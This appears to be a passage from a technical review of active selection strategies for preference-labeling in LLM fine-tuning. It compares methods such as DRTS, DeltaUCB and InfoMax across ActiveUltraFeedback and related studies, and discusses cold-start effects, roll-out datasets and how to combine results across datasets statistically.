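Three options for each of the six parts make 729 settings, or 4,374 runs with two arms and three seeds per setting. Changing one part at a time takes only 13 settings and 78 runs, but it doesn't test combinations of changes, and a strategy that works with a new labeler or a new base model might fail when both change. Drawing 20 of the 729 settings at random takes 120 runs and tests some of these combinations, but it measures the effect of each part less precisely.

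The range of settings tested matters too. Lüth and colleagues point out that earlier image-classification studies found little effect from the number of labels per round, but had tested it only with large starting budgets. One study started with 5,000 labels and compared adding 2,500 or 5,000 per round. For most datasets in their own benchmark, Lüth and colleagues started with 5, 25 or 100 labels per class and added the same number in each round. With ten classes, those starting budgets are 50, 250 and 1,000 labels.

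### Roll-out datasets

The validation paradox keeps a new user from trying out settings first, so a team that tunes its strategy on every dataset it reports hasn't tested what that user would experience. Lüth and colleagues imitate the new user's situation by configuring methods on development datasets, then applying the same methods to roll-out datasets that played no part in the configuration. To their knowledge, nobody had tested fixed active learning settings this way before.

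Their development datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes. The roll-out datasets were ISIC-2019 (images of skin lesions) and MIO-TCD (traffic-camera images). Both have naturally uneven class sizes and are more likely than the CIFAR sets to contain labeling errors.

In preference training, the team should freeze the scoring rule and its constants, the number of candidate responses, the starting budget and the labels per round before looking at any roll-out results. A frozen setting can be a formula, such as a starting budget of 5% of the total. The team can still tune the learning rate on each new dataset if it wrote down the procedure beforehand, gives both arms the same number of trials and counts the labels used for tuning. If the team changes the strategy after a disappointing roll-out, that dataset becomes a development dataset and the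 team needs a new test dataset.

The roll-out data should differ from the development data about as much as future tasks will. Oh and colleagues took both their harmlessness and helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Tuning on one of those tasks and rolling out on the other would be an easier test than moving to UltraFeedback, which has a different source.

### The cold-start problem

With very few labels, active selection can do worse than random selection. Lüth and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Active selection relies on a model trained on those few labels, so the model's mistakes affect which pairs are labeled next. For example, a reward model trained on 100 labels might have learned little except that longer responses win. A rule that picks pairs with large predicted reward gaps would then keep choosing pairs of unequal length, while random selection would still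 sample all kinds of pairs.

Starting with more random labels reduces this risk but leaves fewer labels for the strategy to choose. Suppose a team has 2,000 labels, and each label the strategy chooses well is worth two random ones (own arithmetic):

| Plan | Equivalent random labels | Label-saving ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 1,000 random labels | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Start with 200, and the strategy works at once | 3,800 | 1.9 |
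| Start with 200, but the next 500 are worth only half a random label each | 3,050 | 1.5 |

The small starting budget is better only if the strategy works from the beginning. A team with 500 labels in total needs to know whether it does, and a test that always starts with 1,000 labels can't show that.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* starts with no labels, but its ensemble uses the internal features of a public reward model. The ensemble can therefore probably predict fairly well which responses are better before it receives any labels, which makes the test less severe than it seems.

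### Nine selection methods compared

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the broadest of these comparisons. For every prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each write a response. The models have 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so the responses vary widely in quality. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimates a reward for each response and a range of plausible values. The selection method picks two responses, a large Qwen 3 model labels the pair, and the ensemble learns from the new labels after every 64 prompts.

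Random selection and the UltraFeedback, MaxMin and DeltaQwen rules don't use the ensemble. The other five methods do. To see how they differ, suppose the plausible rewards are 1.8 to 2.2 for response A, 0.5 to 2.5 for B, and –0.3 to 0.3 for C (invented numbers):

- InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted preference is least certain. This is A and B, where the probability that A wins could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.85.
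- Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a reward at random from each range and takes the highest, then draws again until it has a different response. It picks A and B.
- MaxMinLCB takes the response with the best worst-case result, which is A, and pairs it with its most dangerous rival, B.
- Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) pairs the highest response in one draw with the lowest in another. It picks A and C three times in four, and B and C otherwise.
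- DeltaUCB picks the pair that could plausibly have the largest difference. This is B and C, which could differ by 2.8.

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option, so they tend to compare two good responses. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the researchers' own methods, look for pairs with a large quality gap.

The researchers used each finished dataset in two separate experiments, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. In the first, they trained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models recognize better responses. In the second, they fine-tuned the model with DPO and averaged its scores on GSM8K (math problems), IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the other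 four benchmarks. The second column shows the average difference between the labeler's scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Quality gap within pairs (scale of 1 to 5) | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
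| UltraFeedback | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| DTS | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

The two rankings are very different. DeltaQwen is best for fine-tuning and worst for reward models, while InfoMax ties for last in fine-tuning and comes fourth for reward models. The rank correlation is 0.18, or 0.68 without DeltaQwen (own arithmetic). The researchers think DeltaQwen's data lacks variety because every comparison is between the same two models. In fine-tuning, the four methods with the largest quality gaps have the four largest gains.

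The researchers don't say how many seeds they used for these results. In a separate test, they repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five seeds, keeping the responses and labels fixed. The average gains were lower than in the table. DRTS gained 0.114 for fine-tuned models and 0.277 for reward models, and DeltaUCB gained 0.101 and 0.282. DeltaUCB's reward-model gain fell by 0.057, about five times its standard deviation between seeds, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the drop. Tuning may be one reason, because the researchers tried up to 12 ensemble settings for each active method and chose the best ones separately for fine-tuning and for RewardBench 2.

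Averaged over five seeds, both methods still clearly beat random selection in fine-tuning. But for reward models they match random selection's 0.278, so there is little evidence that they improve reward models on these prompts when all 60,000 pairs are available.

Shen and colleagues came to a different conclusion about which pairs are best for reward models. They compared eight scoring rules and found that two versions of D-optimal design, one of which accounts for the pairs already labeled, beat rules such as label entropy, the margin rule and BatchBALD, which uses information gain. Their results were stable across language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The D-optimal rules favor pairs with moderate differences in quality, whereas DeltaUCB is designed to select pairs with the largest differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* didn't include D-optimal design and Shen's team didn't test DeltaUCB,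 so the disagreement could come from the rules, the responses or the labels.

### Where "one-sixth of the data" comes from

The one-sixth figure (10,000 pairs against 60,000) comes from DPO fine-tuning on the UltraFeedback prompts. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB scored higher on average across the four benchmarks than policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen by random selection, the UltraFeedback rule, InfoMax, DTS or MaxMinLCB. Reward models trained with active selection needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without it, a 1.5-fold reduction.

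Random selection improved the fine-tuned model by only 0.046 with all 60,000 pairs, so its curve may have been nearly flat. If it reached that score with only 20,000 pairs, the saving there would be two- to fourfold. At any higher score, random selection would need more than 60,000 pairs, and the saving would be at least sixfold.

AlpacaEval 2 also strongly affects the average. It accounts for about 60% of DRTS's five-seed lead over random selection, and DRTS has no lead on IFEval (own arithmetic).

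The researchers describe the smaller training sets as subsets of the finished datasets. If they drew these subsets at random, the ensemble chose some of the pairs after learning from far more than 10,000 labels, which a team limited to 10,000 labels couldn't reproduce.

### Changing the prompts, the loss and the responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* repeats the comparison on three more prompt sets. Each cell below lists the gain for the fine-tuned model, then the gain for the reward model.

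| Prompts | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | MaxMin | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (60,000) | 0.046 / 0.278 | 0.127 / 0.312 | 0.120 / 0.339 | 0.111 / 0.318 | 0.137 / 0.100 |
| Skywork (80,000) | 0.033 / 0.223 | 0.101 / 0.256 | 0.095 / 0.262 | 0.108 / 0.325 | 0.149 / 0.129 |
| Both combined (140,000) | 0.041 / 0.269 | 0.088 / 0.309 | 0.105 / 0.292 | 0.125 / 0.325 | 0.145 / 0.153 |
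| Tulu 3 (272,000) | 0.052 / 0.360 | 0.107 / 0.348 | 0.114 / 0.383 | 0.138 / 0.344 | 0.124 / 0.085 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB outperform random selection in fine-tuning on all four sets, which is good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on one source of prompts. The evidence comes from three sources, because the combined set contains only prompts from the first two. MaxMin, which needs scores for all 30 responses, beat both methods in fine-tuning on every set except UltraFeedback. This conflicts with the researchers' claim that their methods consistently outperform existing heuristics.

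Changing the training loss had a larger effect. The researchers tried IPO and SimPO, a loss that adjusts the policy's scores for response length:

| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | –0.264 | 0.013 |

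DRTS leads random selection by 0.081 with DPO but by only 0.015 with SimPO, which equals SimPO's standard deviation between seeds on the original UltraFeedback data. Random selection with SimPO also outscores DRTS with DPO, so a team using DPO would gain more from changing the loss than from changing the selection method. Active selection may still need fewer labels with the other losses, because random selection reportedly reached its high scores only with large datasets. Untested combinations can also fail badly. With InfoMax and IPO, the trained model's accuracy on math problems fell from 75.8% to 0.1%.

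The gain depends on the responses as much as on the loss. When DRTS could choose only from the 15 largest models' responses, its gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, below the 0.046 that random selection achieved with all 30 models. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. DRTS therefore needs weak responses to pair with strong ones. In online collection, a single policy generates all the responses, so the quality gaps are likely to be smaller and the result may not hold there.

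All of these tests used the same base model, and the main comparisons used the same labeler. In early experiments, the researchers tried a Skywork reward model that scored higher on RewardBench 2 than their labeler (0.839 against 0.744). Training on its labels made the fine-tuned models significantly worse, so a labeler's benchmark score doesn't reliably predict how useful its labels will be.

### One strategy on different models

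Several teams have tested Muldrew and colleagues' combination of entropy and margin. In the original tests, it beat random selection with GPT-2 on movie reviews and with Pythia on summaries of Reddit posts. Lin and colleagues later used it as a baseline on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, where it did well with Gemma 2B but worse than random selection with Llama 2 7B.

The researchers suggest that the margin rule finds fewer confident mistakes as the policy improves, so later labels improve the policy little. This fits the Llama 2 results, where the rule started well and then fell behind, but it doesn't explain why the rule didn't also fall behind with Gemma, unless Gemma's predictions stayed inaccurate for longer. They also expect selection methods to differ less on larger models and on very noisy data.

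In another experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained both on each of three sets of preference pairs. One set gave the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. The best pairs to label may therefore depend on what the model has already learned. With only three sets, though, such a reversal would happen half the time if the rankings were random (own arithmetic).

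The largest collection of results for this type of strategy comes from Oh and colleagues, who tested it in 27 combinations of task, labeler and model. Each cell below gives the number of combinations in which random selection had the higher average win rate, followed by the number in which active selection did (own count):

| Labeler | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
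| Beaver | 0–3 | – | – |
| DeBERTa | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Skywork | 2–1 | 2–1 | 0–3 |
| GPT-5 family | 3–0 | – | 3–0 |
| Total | 6–6 | 5–1 | 6–3 |

Random selection leads in 17 combinations and active selection in 10. A sign test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each strategy had an equal chance of leading:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=17}^{27}\binom{27}{k}\Big/2^{27} \approx 0.25$$

A fair coin would produce such a split about a quarter of the time, so the count alone doesn't show that random selection is better. Even this $p$ value is too small, because the test treats the 27 results as independent, although they come from only three tasks and four models. The three GPT-5 results on UltraFeedback, for example, share prompts and a base model, and their labelers are closely related, so they are close to being one result counted three times. If this overlap doubles the variance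 of the count, $p$ rises to about 0.4. Counting each task once would leave three results, and even a lead in all three would give a $p$ of 0.25 (own arithmetic).

These are the ten combinations in which active selection did better:

| Task and labeler | Model | Active lead, in points | Standard deviation of the random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 22.8 | 38.7 |
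| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 21.0 | 19.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 18.9 | 22.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 18.5 | 32.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 7.5 | 25.8 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma 2B | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.6 | 3.2 |
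| Harmlessness, Beaver | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3 | 4.9 |

In the top five rows, the random runs varied so much that at least one probably collapsed. In the other five, active selection led by 3 points or less. The reversals therefore seem to come mainly from how often training collapsed with random selection. They also depend more on the labeler than on the model. Active selection never led with a GPT-5 labeler, but it led with all three models when Skywork labeled the UltraFeedback pairs.

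### Combining results across datasets

Listing the gap and its interval for every dataset leaves out the least. However, readers can't tell from a long list what to expect on the next dataset, and they may pick the row that suits them. An average is easier to use but depends on the weights. In the results from Oh and colleagues, random selection leads by 2.2 points on average over the 27 combinations. Averaging within each task and then across the three tasks raises the lead to 3.1 points, because harmlessness has the most combinations and was the only task on which active selection had the higher average (own arithmetic).

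Label-saving ratios should be averaged with the geometric mean. If a strategy needs a quarter as many labels as the baseline on one dataset and four times as many on another, its ratios are 4 and 0.25. Their ordinary average is about 2.1, which looks like a twofold saving. Their geometric mean is 1, which is correct because the two results cancel. If some ratios are known only as lower limits, the median is often still usable.

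Ranks allow comparisons between datasets that use different scales, but they hide the size of the differences. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s fine-tuning results on UltraFeedback prompts, MaxMin was 0.065 ahead of random selection, and random selection was only 0.010 ahead of the UltraFeedback rule, but each gap counts as one rank. A method's rank can also differ between outcomes. DeltaQwen's average rank over the four prompt sets is 1.25 for fine-tuning and 9 for reward models (own arithmetic), and combining them into a single rank of about 5 would hide that difference.

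A multilevel model estimates the average effect and how much it varies. For the gap $g_{dm}$ on dataset $d$ with base model $m$, a simple version is

$$g_{dm} = \mu + u_d + v_m + e_{dm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap, $u_d$ and $v_m$ are the adjustments for the dataset and the base model, and $e_{dm}$ is everything else, including noise. This statistical model moves noisy results toward the average. Suppose a dataset has a measured gap of 8 points with a standard error of 4, the average gap is 1, and true gaps vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 3. If we ignore the base model, the estimate for that dataset becomes $1 + \frac{9}{9+16}\times 7 \approx 3.5$ points.

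This can hide a real exception by treating it as noise. The usual version also assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong if a few runs collapse. It also treats the datasets as a random sample of future tasks, although researchers usually choose them because they are public and familiar.

With few datasets, the model's estimate of how much the gap varies is very imprecise. If we treat the three task averages from Oh and colleagues as three data points, active selection trails by 3.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from 15 points behind to 9 ahead. The interval for the gap on a fourth task is wider, from 27 points behind to 21 ahead. With ten tasks and the same spread, the interval for the average would shrink to 3.4 points either side, but the interval for the next task would still be about 11 points either side (own arithmetic). Testing more tasks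 improves the estimate of the spread but doesn't reduce the spread itself, so the interval for the next task is the relevant one for a team with a new task.
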